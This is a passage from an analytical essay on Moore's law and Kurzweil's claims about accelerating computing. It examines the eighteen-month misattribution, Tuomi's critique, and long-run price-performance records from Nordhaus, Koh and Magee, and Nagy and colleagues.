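Moore's 1975 chart also leaves out chips from 1965 to 1968, because no product of those years came near the limit of what manufacturers could make. That was reasonable for a chart of that limit. But Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining how Moore had selected the chips, so it looked like a record of nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months, and people counted that as close enough to the new rate for Moore's law to hold.

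Still, the revisions can't explain the whole record, because Moore announced the two-year rate in advance, in 1975. The Computer History Museum's *2015* compares an Intel processor of 1971, with 2,300 transistors, to an Nvidia chip of 2015, with 8 billion. That is growth of 41% a year, or a doubling every two years. Comparing two chips doesn't show how irregular the growth was between them, and Tuomi found a lot of irregularity in Intel's processors, but the two-year rate was still a good forecast over forty years.

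Companies also worked to make the forecast come true. Moore told Scientific American that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers knew they had to keep up with it to stay competitive. Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law to drive innovation and sell chips. Intel depended on other companies for materials and machines, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law across the industry and set up shared roadmaps to keep everyone on schedule. If that is right, the trend has been steady partly because companies planned it, and it could end when staying on schedule costs more than it earns.

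### House's sum

Several accounts name House as the source of the eighteen-month figure, including the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015). eWeek reports that Moore himself credited House in a conference speech. Semiconductor Engineering dates the figure to around 1975 and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. The Los Angeles Times and eWeek both make the common mistake of describing it as a doubling of complexity or of transistors. According to Tuomi, Moore explained that his colleague had combined the two-year rule for components with the rise in clock frequency to estimate how fast processors would improve.

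The sum is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a chip's performance is proportional to its number of components multiplied by their speed. The growth rates then add:

1/T(performance) = 1/T(components) + 1/T(speed).

If the number of components doubles every 24 months and their speed doubles every 72 months, performance doubles every 18 months, because 1/24 + 1/72 = 1/18. House's figure therefore requires speed to grow by only about 12% a year. Shrinking transistors could account for that growth. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, said that the smallest features on a chip had halved in size about every six years. If transistors speed up in proportion as they shrink, their speed doubles about every 72 months.

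In Kurzweil's version, speed doubles every 24 months, as the number of transistors does, so performance doubles every 12 months (1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12). His doubling time is shorter than House's eighteen months because he has circuits getting 41% faster each year rather than 12%. Both calculations fail once clock speeds stop rising, as they did in the mid-2000s.

Eighteen months was a little optimistic even for performance. In the same 1997 speech, Moore said that Intel's processors had become about 20,000 times more powerful since the first one in 1971, which means their power doubled every 22 months. He expected it to double every 18 to 24 months for the next several years. eWeek later reported his estimate that the number of instructions a processor carries out per second had doubled about every 20 months.

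### How Moore got the credit

In September 1997, Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." At an Intel conference at the end of that month, he gave the speech just mentioned. The host introduced him with a joke in which Moore went fishing, wondered how often the number of transistors would double, caught 18 fish and settled on 18 months.

Others have mistakenly attributed the eighteen-month figure to Moore. In 2002, Tuomi found a passage on Intel's own website that attributed it to Moore's original paper. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote that Moore had predicted it in 1965, and Scientific American repeated the claim in 2001, four years after publishing Moore's denial. The industry's international roadmap for 2001 defined Moore's law as a doubling of components every eighteen months, but used a three-year doubling period in its near-term forecasts for processors.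 In 2009, Stanford eCorner's *Betting on the Future of Moore's Law*, a summary of a talk by Intel's former chairman Craig Barrett, gave eighteen months as Moore's prediction for transistors.

### From components to prices

The meaning of Moore's law was changing at the same time. According to Tuomi, people applied the eighteen-month figure to transistors in the 1980s, to processor power by the early 1990s, and to the computing power available at a fixed cost later in that decade. Each step requires an assumption that Moore's component counts do not support.

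Estimating processing power from the number of components assumes that extra components do proportionally more work. Estimating a whole computer's performance from its processor assumes that memory, disks and software keep up. The storage density of disks grew about as fast as transistor counts, according to the Computer History Museum, but their speed lagged far behind because they have moving parts.

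Inferring the price of computing from its power assumes that buyers benefit from better technology at a steady rate, but prices also depend on manufacturers' capacity and customers' demand. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that the price of memory chips had dropped by 80% in a year, which is a halving about every five months. He described this as one of the industry's periodic slumps, in which companies keep their factories running and sell the chips for whatever they can get.

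As Tuomi notes, the later versions could be true even if Moore never stated them. Eighteen months is about right as the halving time for the price of a component. Moore forecast in 1965 that the cost of making a component would fall to a tenth in five years, which works out to a halving every eighteen months, though he did not put it that way. In 1997 he reported that the average price of a transistor had fallen by almost six orders of magnitude in thirty years, which is also a halving roughly every eighteen months.

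But Kurzweil's claim is about calculations per dollar, and the price of a transistor does not determine the price of a calculation. By Moore's method of estimating, about half of all transistors in 1997 were in memory chips, where they stored data rather than calculating. Transistors in processors were also getting faster, so the price of a calculation could fall more quickly than the price of a transistor.

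## Why did Kurzweil and Tuomi disagree about the same industry?

Kurzweil and Tuomi measured different things and meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi looked mainly at Intel's processors and at the prices of chips and desktop computers, and asked whether they had improved at a regular pace. Kurzweil asked how much more computing a dollar bought after several decades, and cared less whether the pace varied along the way.

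In his 2002 paper, Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid." He followed it in 2003 with a paper on Kurzweil's claims, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*. Kurzweil published a reply that year, and Tuomi answered it.

Neither Kurzweil nor Tuomi accepted eighteen months as Moore's figure, and both thought that the choice between one year and three makes an enormous difference over several decades. Kling, in *The Pessimist*, took Tuomi's evidence to point to a doubling time closer to three years, whereas Kurzweil's dates depend on one closer to a year.

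### Counting Intel's transistors

Tuomi started from the 2,250 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, and doubled them every eighteen months until 2000. Those 19.3 doublings would produce about 1.5 billion transistors. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million, so the rule predicts about 35 times too many, which Tuomi gives as an error of 3,400%.

The same two chips are good evidence for the rule Moore actually proposed in 1975, a doubling every two years. Going from 2,250 transistors to 42 million takes 14.2 doublings, or one every 24.5 months. Doubling every 24 months would have given 52 million, about 10 million too many. The 3,400% error is therefore an argument against the misquotation, which Kurzweil was not defending. He also thought that the number of transistors on a processor doubled every 24 months.

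Tuomi has a better case when he looks at 1971 to 2000. He fitted trends to nearly all of Intel's processors and found that their transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. In June 1998 Intel released a Celeron with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later it released a second version with 19 million. The extra transistors were cache, a small, fast memory for frequently used data, which Intel had previously put on separate chips. From that first Celeron to the Pentium 4, transistor counts doubled about once a year.

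Tuomi remarks that Intel seemed to be "again in the memory business", a fair warning against inferring processing power from transistor counts. But Moore had always counted memory components, and cache does make programs run faster. Tuomi describes the surge but gives no doubling time for it, so his three figures make the industry look slower than it was. The overall average of 24.5 months includes both the slow years and the surge.

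### Which year does a chip belong to?

A chip typically stays on sale for about ten years, and its price falls steeply during that time. Tuomi points out that most charts of Moore's law lack an explanation of how their makers chose a date for each chip. His example is the 16-kilobit memory chip, which was available in 1976 but, judging by the number shipped, perhaps belongs in 1983.

Engineers demonstrated a one-gigabit memory chip in 1997, manufacturers introduced it in 1999, and the industry expected volume production in 2003. The chip stores 65,536 times as much as the 16-kilobit chip, which is exactly 16 doublings, but how long those doublings took depends on which dates are used.

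| Date for the 16-kilobit chip | Date for the one-gigabit chip | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976, available | 1999, introduced | 17 months |
| 1983, high volume | 2003, expected volume production | 15 months |
| 1976, available | 2003, expected volume production | 20 months |
| 1983, high volume | 1997, demonstrated | 10.5 months |

Mixing dates from different stages of a chip's life can nearly halve the calculated doubling time. If both dates refer to the same stage, the answers are only two months apart. Tuomi's objection is therefore serious for short periods and for charts that mix several kinds of date, but much less serious for long, consistent records.

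The table also shows that memory chips grew faster than processors. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, who found that the capacity of the standard memory chip quadrupled every three years, or doubled every eighteen months, for two decades until about 1998. So the familiar eighteen-month figure was right for one important kind of chip, although Tuomi's test on Intel's processors could not have revealed it.

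The choice of release dates also affects Tuomi's own fits. He illustrates the period in which he found a doubling time of 33 months with an 80386 chip from 1988, which had 275,000 transistors, and an 80486 chip from late 1992, which had 1.4 million. These imply a doubling every 20 to 26 months. But the 80386 first went on sale in 1985, and counting from then gives about 36 months. Intel sold the 80386 in at least ten versions, and Tuomi plots later versions at their own release dates. A low-power version of an old design therefore appears on the chart as a new chip showing no progress, which flattens the fitted line.

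### Speed and price

Tuomi found even slower progress in processor speed. The number of instructions Intel's chips carried out per second grew about tenfold in the first decade, doubling every three years or a little over, and the best fit for the next decade gave about the same rate. Moore's own estimate works out to a doubling every 22 months. Part of the gap probably comes, again, from Tuomi including cheap and low-power versions, whereas Moore compared Intel's best chips.

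Tuomi's own data contradict one of his arguments about speed. He thought that clock frequencies rose too slowly in the 1980s to be combined with Moore's two-year rule to give eighteen months, as House had done. But in his data, clock frequencies rose fourfold in the first decade, so they doubled every five years. Since growth rates add, doubling times of 24 and 60 months combine to give about 17 months (1/24 + 1/60 = 1/17.1), which is shorter than House's eighteen.

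Tuomi also doubted that anyone could measure computing power. An instruction may process one bit or a thousand, so counting instructions can mislead. Computer makers set up standard test programs in the late 1980s, but some makers soon adjusted their compilers, the software that translates programs into machine code, to do well on those tests. Meanwhile, new software used up much of the extra speed. Moore complained that many tasks took longer on his new computer than on an older one with less than a third of the clock frequency, because the new one ran Windows 95. A month after Tuomi's paper, Tweney accepted the three-year doubling time in the magazine column *Does Moore's Law still hold true?* and argued that most companies already had more speed than they needed.

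These complaints are reasonable for office computing, but they matter less for Kurzweil's forecast, because researchers simulating a brain would not have to run Windows. They would still need software that kept the hardware busy, and peak speed is a poor guide to whether they would have it.

The price of a computer is almost useless by itself because it doesn't account for improvements in the machine. The median desktop computer cost roughly twice as much in 1990 as in 1976, and by 1999 its price had fallen to about its 1978 level. But computers had become far better, so economists try to work out what the improvements were worth. In the hedonic method, they compare machines on sale at the same time. If a computer with a 100 MHz processor costs $500 more than an otherwise identical one with a 60 MHz processor, they value the extra speed at $500. If the faster computer sells a year later for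 what the slower one used to cost, they count $500 of improvement.

Tuomi drew his chip prices from work by Grimm and most of his desktop prices from Berndt and colleagues. He converted price falls into halving times incorrectly, getting 50, 28 and 24 months for the three desktop periods. The table shows the corrected figures.

| Product | Years | Fall in quality-adjusted price per year | Halving time |
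|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 1974–1979 | 41% | 16 months |
| Memory chips | 1980–1985 | 37% | 18 months |
| Memory chips | 1986–1996 | 19% | 39 months |
| Processors | 1985–1996 | 35% | 19 months |
| Desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| Desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |

The desktop prices seem to fit Kurzweil's thesis, since their halving time gets shorter in each period, but the halving time of memory prices gets longer. Individual years varied even more than these averages. Processor prices fell by 12% in 1988 and by 66% in 1995.

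The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of product. Cole and colleagues estimated the fall in computer processor prices from 1972 to 1984 in two ways. The hedonic method gave 19.2% a year, a halving in 39 months. Following the price of each model while it stayed on sale gave 8.5% a year, a halving in nearly eight years. This second method can miss the improvement when a better model replaces an old one.

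Tuomi concluded from disagreements like this that economists don't know how to measure quality-adjusted computer prices or how these prices have changed. He may be right, but this conflicts with his other conclusion, that the evidence contradicts a halving every eighteen months. If the measurements are too poor to establish a trend, they can't rule out that rate, especially since several of his corrected figures are close to it.

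### Kurzweil's doubling times

Kurzweil replied with a different doubling time for each measure. His figures are below, with the nearest figures in Tuomi's paper, corrected where necessary.

| Quantity | Kurzweil | Tuomi |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 36 months | 36 months, for density from finer lines |
| Transistors per processor | 24 months | 22, then 33, then 54 months |
| Processor performance | about 22 months | a little over 36 months |
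| Cost per transistor | 19 months | no direct figure; memory prices, 16 to 39 months |
| Cost per transistor-cycle | about 13 months | no direct figure; processor prices, 19 months |

The 36 months for feature size makes sense if it refers to area. Moore said the smallest features halve in width every six years, and a square whose sides shrink at that pace loses half its area in three years.

Kurzweil's case for a doubling time close to a year depends on the last row. A transistor-cycle is one transistor available for one tick of the chip's clock. A chip with 10 million transistors running at 100 million ticks per second provides 10^15 transistor-cycles per second. Its cost per transistor-cycle falls if transistors get cheaper or if the clock gets faster, and the two rates add:

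1/T(transistor-cycle cost) = 1/T(transistor cost) + 1/T(clock).

If the left side is 13 months and the cost of a transistor halves every 19 months, clock speed has to double about every 41 months. This is plausible for the period, since clock frequencies in Tuomi's data doubled every 60 months at first and about every 33 months from 1986 to 1995. Kurzweil then argues that other innovations, such as starting on one instruction before finishing the previous one, shorten the doubling time from 13 months to a year.

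Kurzweil also offered a simpler argument from his own experience. At MIT in 1967 he had used a computer that cost "several million dollars" and executed a quarter of a million instructions per second. By 2003 he had a $2,000 notebook that executed a billion. The notebook was 4,000 times as fast, which is 12 doublings. If the old machine cost $2 million, the price had dropped by a factor of 1,000, which is another 10. Speed per dollar had therefore doubled 22 times in 36 years, or about once every 20 months. A starting price of $5 million would shorten the doubling time to 18.6 months.

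The comparison shows that computers improved greatly over those 36 years, but that the long-run average was far slower than a doubling every year. Yearly doubling would have made computing 69 billion times cheaper. On these figures it became about 4 million times cheaper, so the yearly rule overstates the improvement by a factor of about 17,000.

Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap a little. American consumer prices rose about five and a half times between 1967 and 2003, so if the $2 million was in 1967 dollars, the real improvement was about 22-million-fold and the doubling time just under 18 months. Kurzweil's fitted curve, on which the doubling time was still shrinking in those years, gives a 35-million-fold improvement. The real improvement is therefore reasonably close to his curve but far below what his slogan of yearly doubling would give. Two computers give only an average doubling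 time, so they can't show whether it was shrinking.

### Does every transistor work on every tick?

Transistor-cycles measure computing only if each transistor does a fixed amount of useful work per clock cycle. Many don't, including the more than half of the enlarged Celeron's transistors that stored data. Raising the clock frequency can also add less computing power than expected, because the rest of the computer may not keep up. Tuomi reports a complaint by Intel's competitor AMD that Intel had to run its clocks ever faster to match what others achieved through better design. AMD had an obvious interest in saying so, but Kurzweil himself, in explaining why component counts are inadequate, makes the general point that clock cycles are not the same as useful work.

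The other figures in Kurzweil's table allow a check. They show the number of transistors on a processor doubling every 24 months while the cost of each transistor halves every 19. The price of a whole processor then falls slowly, halving about every 91 months, because 1/19 − 1/24 = 1/91. The performance of a processor doubles every 22 months. Putting performance and price together gives

1/T(performance per dollar) = 1/22 + 1/91 = 1/17.7.

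By Kurzweil's own figures, the performance that a dollar bought doubled about every eighteen months. The transistor-cycle argument gives thirteen months because it assumes that all the added transistors and clock cycles contribute fully to performance. The step from thirteen months to twelve is even weaker, because the innovations he adds include cache, which designers build from transistors he has already counted.

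The doubling time of 17.7 months could be wrong for two reasons. The cost per transistor is an average over all chips, including memory, and the cost for processors may have fallen at a different rate. The performance figure may also be too low if it counts instructions, because later chips did more with each one. Intel's first microprocessor handled four bits at a time, and its processors of 2003 mostly handled 32, which adds three doublings. Spread over those 32 years, they would shorten the doubling time to about 15 or 16 months, which is closer to Kurzweil's one year but still longer.

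### Bursts and averages

Kurzweil also complained that Tuomi was trying to prove that "the world of information technology is flat (i.e., linear)", which Tuomi had not claimed. Rieber traces the quarrel to the word "exponential". Tuomi used it strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely. Tuomi thought that semiconductors had improved astonishingly fast but irregularly, so he concluded that there was no exponential trend.

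That inference does not follow, because a quantity can grow unevenly and still have a stable average rate over decades. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tested whether chips had grown at such a rate. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they selected the densest chip, first from Fairchild and then from Intel, so that cheap late versions of old designs would not lower the trend. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later, close to Moore's two forecasts. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. The rest of the growth came from larger chips, whose area doubled every 8.3 years.

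Steady growth at these rates did not fit the density data well, because density stayed above or below the trend for years at a time. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit from a series of six S-curves, even after a statistical penalty for the extra parameters. In a typical wave, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three or more. Tuomi was therefore right that progress was irregular. But a tenfold increase every nine years is the same average pace as a doubling every 33 months, so the bursts and pauses largely cancel out.

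A temporary pause in chip improvement is a small problem for a forecast like Kurzweil's. If chips stop improving for three years and then catch up, the predicted date may not move at all, and if they never catch up, it moves by three years. A lasting change in the growth rate is much worse because the error keeps growing. This happened in the early 1970s, when the doubling time for chip density rose from 17 to 33 months. That change does not directly contradict Kurzweil, because it concerns density rather than computing per dollar, but it shows that a growth rate can change permanently within one of his paradigms.

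Tuomi and Kurzweil also explained differently why growth kept recovering. Kurzweil says engineers find a new way to build computers when the old one nears its limits, while Tuomi stresses new customers. Calculators rescued the chip industry when it could not find enough uses for complex circuits in the 1960s, as did the IBM PC in the mid-1980s and the Web in the 1990s. When there were too few buyers, progress could stop. Intel's processors did not get faster for about three and a half years after 1982, and during that time the industry built factories for expected orders, only about a third of which arrived.

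Burg and Ausubel partly support both Kurzweil and Tuomi. They link the waves to advances in manufacturing, such as a new type of transistor or a finer way of printing circuits, but they also suggest that companies pause between waves to earn back their investment. Kurzweil's equations allow for such pauses only if spending on computing stops growing smoothly, and he assumed steady growth.

Tuomi expected that demand would soon limit the growth of chips, because by 2002 they had become a noticeable part of the whole economy. Exponential growth, he wrote, "usually ends when it starts to matter." His prediction was premature for transistor counts. According to *Neuromorphic engineering*, a modern graphics chip has 200 billion transistors. The Pentium 4, where Tuomi's data stopped, had 42 million. The count has therefore still doubled about every two years, although a graphics chip is a different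 kind of product from a desktop processor.

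## What do long records of computing costs show up to 2006?

Kurzweil and Tuomi argued mainly about chips and computers since the late 1960s, a period too short to test whether the doubling time shrinks over a century. Longer records start with clerks who added figures by hand. In these records, the computing a dollar buys doubled about every eighteen months on average between 1945 and 2006, and about once a year after 1985. The doubling time shortened over the whole century, but it is much less clear whether it did so smoothly, as Kurzweil thinks, or in a few jumps.

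### One scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from manual arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006, and put their computing power on a single scale. One unit is the speed of a person who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus combined several. He rated machines from before about 1944 by how fast they add. For computers up to the 1970s, he used a formula that also accounts for memory and the time needed to get data in and out. For later ones, he used instructions per second and then standard test programs, which include playing chess and simulating car crashes. He linked each test to the next through machines rated on both. For example, the VAX 11-780 minicomputer is rated by convention at one million instructions per second, and it rates about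 150 million units on Nordhaus's scale, so a computer that performs ten million instructions per second rates about 1.5 billion.

Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked it by comparing the two ends directly. He had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took about six minutes. From the timings, he calculated that the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand. The chained scale gave 410 billion. The two figures differ by only about a fifth of a doubling, but the check covers just arithmetic.

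Nordhaus then divided the cost of owning and running each machine by its power. He assumed that owning a machine for a year costs 20% of its purchase price, half in interest and half in depreciation, and that the owner uses it for 2,000 hours a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs ten cents an hour, plus running costs. He adjusted all costs for inflation.

The data from before 1945 are weak. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Many of these machines could not multiply, so he assumed their users multiplied by repeated addition. His figures for manual work come partly from a 1909 booklet by Burroughs, which sold calculators and so had a reason to understate how fast clerks worked. Speed also depends heavily on the operator's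 skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120 seconds. The champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person working by hand, but the lowest grade of licensed abacus user was only about 10% faster.

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is off by 1.6 doublings. Computing power rose perhaps tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, between the skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, so one bad estimate could account for about half of those doublings. The same error would hardly matter after 1945, because computing power doubled about 41 times in that period.

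### Doubling times by decade

Nordhaus fitted a trend to 235 observations and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Before 1945, the cost of a calculation fell by 0.6% a year, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, so he could not distinguish the trend from zero. When he estimated the date of the break instead of fixing it at 1945, 1944 fitted best, though neighbouring years fitted almost as well. Engineers were then starting to build computers from relays and vacuum tubes, and the idea of storing a program in memory appeared soon afterwards.

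His rates are logarithmic, so they are easy to misread. He gives a decline of 74.3% a year for 1985–1995, which is an ordinary fall of 52%, because e^(−0.743) is 0.48. The doubling time is 0.9 years, but a reader who took 74.3% for an ordinary fall would calculate six months.

| Years | Logarithmic decline per year | Ordinary price fall per year | Doubling time | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve, mid-period |
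|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 36% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 35% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 30% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 19% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 52% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 46% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil's yearly doubling fits the two decades in which he developed and published his thesis. Computing per dollar doubled about 20 times from 1985 to 2006. From 1945 to 2006, it doubled 41 times, or once every 17.7 months on average. The familiar eighteen months therefore describes the postwar average well.

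Kurzweil's curve gives 38 doublings for the same 61 years, so he and Nordhaus nearly agree on the total. But on Kurzweil's curve the doubling time shrinks steadily, whereas in Nordhaus's data it lengthened for forty years and then suddenly fell by more than two thirds.

Only two of the changes in slope, in 1945 and 1985, are clearly statistically significant. Nordhaus fixed the possible turning points ten years apart, so a change that happened in 1982 or 1988 would also appear in his results as 1985. The slowdown between 1945 and 1985 is less certain, and he wrote that he could not establish its timing or cause. In a different calculation, based on the typical machine of each decade, the slowdown starts earlier and is milder.

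Nordhaus's rates are also faster than those of economists who track the price of whole computers. Two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s found real price declines of 37 and 38% a year, while his figure for nearly the same years is 57.5%. If these are all logarithmic rates, the doubling time is about 22 months in the studies and 14 or 15 in his index. One reason for the gap is that the price of a whole computer also covers disks, software and the case, which don't get cheaper as fast as processing does. In late 2005, the processor accounted for only $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. Nordhaus's measure is better for a forecast about raw computing.

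The choice of test also affects the measured growth rate. On WorldBench, a set of tests for personal computers, performance per dollar grew by 52% a year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 62% for the machines in Nordhaus's index. These rates correspond to doubling times of 16 and 13 months, so yearly doubling is towards the fast end of what the records of the 1990s support.

### Storage, transmission and computation

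Kurzweil applies his law to information technology in general, so records of storage and communication are also relevant. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT assembled such records in 2006. They followed each function, such as storing information, through every technology that people had used for it. The storage record runs from punched cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the computation record runs from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) repeats the resulting rates and extends the method to energy. The doubling times below treat their percentages as ordinary yearly growth. If the percentages are logarithmic, the doubling times are about 8 to 15% shorter.

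| Quantity | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information stored per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% | 3.7 years |
| Information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% | 3.0 years |
| Bandwidth of a cable | 1850–2004 | 18.9% | 4.0 years |
| Bandwidth per dollar and length of cable | 1850–2004 | 19.1% | 4.0 years |
| Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% | 2.2 years |
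| Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% | 2.6 years |

Computation has improved fastest, but its long-run doubling time is still more than two years, compared with Kurzweil's one, because the average includes the slow decades before the war.

Koh and Magee concluded that progress in each function was exponential, with no jumps when one technology replaced another and no signs of levelling off. They also argued that this progress could not in general be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chipmakers may have worked to keep up with Moore's law, but nobody in 1900 was trying to keep up with a trend that researchers discovered a century later. This is a good argument against attributing all the progress to Moore's law, but it does not explain the rate of progress or show whether that rate was constant.

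A straight line on a logarithmic chart accounts for 95% of the variation in their series for calculations per dollar. This is not strong evidence for a constant rate, because almost any rising line captures most of the variation when a quantity grows more than a trillionfold. A straight line can fit that well even if the data curve upwards, in which case it runs too high in the middle of the record and too low at both ends.

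### Testing for acceleration

To find out whether the lines bend, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, went back to Koh and Magee's six series. They kept only the record-setting machines, those that beat everything before them. They then fitted a family of curves that includes the ordinary exponential as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

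Here y is performance, and α and β set its level and its pace. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and faster if λ is negative. With a negative λ, performance reaches infinity on a definite date, and λ = −1 gives von Foerster's curve for world population.

The formula has a simple consequence for doubling times. The growth rate at time t is β/(1 + λ(α + βt)), and dividing 0.693 by it gives

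T = 0.693 (1 + λα + λβt)/β.

So the doubling time T changes by 0.693λ years every year. If λ were −0.04, for example, T would shrink by 2.8 years per century. A doubling time of 4 years in 1900 would fall to 1.2 years by 2000 and reach zero in the 2040s.

Nagy and colleagues also corrected a common statistical mistake. An ordinary regression treats each data point as independent evidence, but when one machine is far ahead of the trend, machines from around the same time tend to be ahead too. Ten such machines in a row provide less evidence than ten independent ones. The model therefore allows errors to be correlated, with the correlation weakening as the time between machines grows.

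λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected constant exponential growth for storage, transmission and computation. This result is the best statistical support for Kurzweil's claim that doubling times have shrunk, and it does not depend on his list of machines.

They then compared four curves: a simple exponential, their hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break. Because a more flexible curve nearly always fits better, they used a score that penalizes each adjustable number. The penalty per number is the natural logarithm of the number of data points, or about 3 for a series of 20 records. Even with this penalty, the two-piece curve had the best score in five of the six series. The hyperbola beat the double exponential in four of the six. But the differences among these three curves were too small to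 choose between them, and Nagy and colleagues noted that the double exponential, which came third, might still predict best.

Kurzweil objects to the hyperbola because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a finite world. That is a reason to think hyperbolic growth must stop before it reaches infinity, but it doesn't show that growth has followed some other curve so far. The follow-up *singularity as phase transition* (2011) criticizes influential writers for neglecting hyperbolic curves. These curves are not much use for setting dates, though, because Nagy and colleagues found too much uncertainty about when they reach infinity.

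The fitted curves also provide little evidence about what causes the acceleration. Nagy and colleagues offered an explanation that needs neither of Kurzweil's feedback loops. In their model, an innovation has many requirements and arrives when the last of them is ready. With some assumptions about costs, the statistics of when that last requirement is ready lead to their formula. Growth in the model is faster than exponential if every requirement is certain to be ready by some finite date. That assumption more or less builds in the finite end date, so the explanation is no more secure than Kurzweil's, but it shows that quite different mechanisms can produce the same acceleration.

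### The same past, different forecasts

Curves that fit the past almost equally well can give very different forecasts. Suppose computing per dollar, starting in 1900, had doubled 17 times by 1950 and a total of 48 times by 2000, which is close to Kurzweil's curve. A double exponential, a hyperbola and a two-piece exponential that changes its growth rate in 1950 can all pass through those points.

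| Curve | Doublings, 2000–2030 | Growth, 2000–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-piece exponential | 19 | 400,000-fold |
| Double exponential | 30 | 900 million-fold |
| Hyperbola | 51 | 3 quadrillion-fold |

The hyperbola then becomes infinite around the end of 2040, but between 1900 and 2000 it stays within a factor of two of the double exponential. The two-piece line differs from the double exponential by more, but still by less than a factor of nine, over a century in which growth exceeded fourteen orders of magnitude. Early estimates for a single machine can be off by a factor of three, and machines on sale in the same year differ in value for money, so data of this quality can't easily distinguish between the curves.

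The three curves differ mainly in how the growth rate will change, and a record of levels gives only indirect evidence of that. A small error in a curve's bend has little effect on its fit to the data, but the resulting forecast error grows the further ahead the curve is extended.

### Which machines belong on the chart?

The shape of the curve in a long chart of computing depends on which machines are included, and this choice matters most for the years before 1940.

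| Record | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | before 1945 | no measurable trend |
| *What Next?* | 1890–1960 | 7 years |
| Koh and Magee's data, extended | 48 years before the 1940s | 6 years |
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 1900–1940 | 3.2 years |

The second row is from *What Next?*, which lists research goals for computing and gives a short history of its growth. The third is from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compares several of these datasets. Over forty years, Kurzweil's curve rises about 6,000-fold, while Nordhaus's trend implies an improvement of less than a third.

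Part of the gap comes from how each author selects machines. Nordhaus fits a line through all of his, Kurzweil chose famous ones, and Koh and Magee follow the record holders. A series of records can never fall, and it may rise just because more data survive from later years, since the best of two hundred machines will usually beat the best of ten even if the technology has not changed.

Another part comes from how they count costs. Kurzweil divides a machine's speed by its price, while Nordhaus also includes the cost of running it. This probably matters most for early calculators, because a clerk had to be paid to operate them.

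After 1940 the records agree much better. AI Impacts reports that in three analyses, performance per dollar, measured in instructions per second, grew tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years, or doubled every 18 to 20 months. This agreement means less than it seems to, because the analyses share sources. Nordhaus's index and Koh and Magee's data both draw on the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose table Kurzweil also used. The third analysis, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, relies on a list of computers compiled by John McCallum, and Nordhaus's 2007 index takes many of its later machines from the same list.

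The unit of measurement can matter even within one dataset. When Sandberg and Bostrom counted floating-point operations, the arithmetic scientists do on long decimal numbers, performance per dollar grew tenfold only every 7.7 years, a doubling every 28 months. AI Impacts also examined a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware for a billion such operations per second, which gives a doubling every 14 months. Selecting the cheapest configuration anyone has claimed tends to produce a fast trend. AI Impacts also found the table dubious because it had few citations and very little data from before 1997, and could not confirm the latest entry.

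Rieber and her co-author Luke Muehlhauser could not find the data sources for the chart in Kurzweil's 2012 book or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. American prices rose roughly twentyfold over the twentieth century, so leaving out the adjustment would understate growth by about four doublings. That is a modest error in a total of nearly fifty, but much of the inflation came after 1965, so the error would weaken Kurzweil's thesis by making recent growth look slower and the bend less pronounced.

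### Smooth acceleration or a few changes of regime?

Kurzweil sees one process that has been speeding up since at least 1900. Nordhaus sees slow progress until the Second World War, then a sharp break followed by fast but uneven progress. *What Next?* also divides the history into separate growth curves, with a doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960 and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985.

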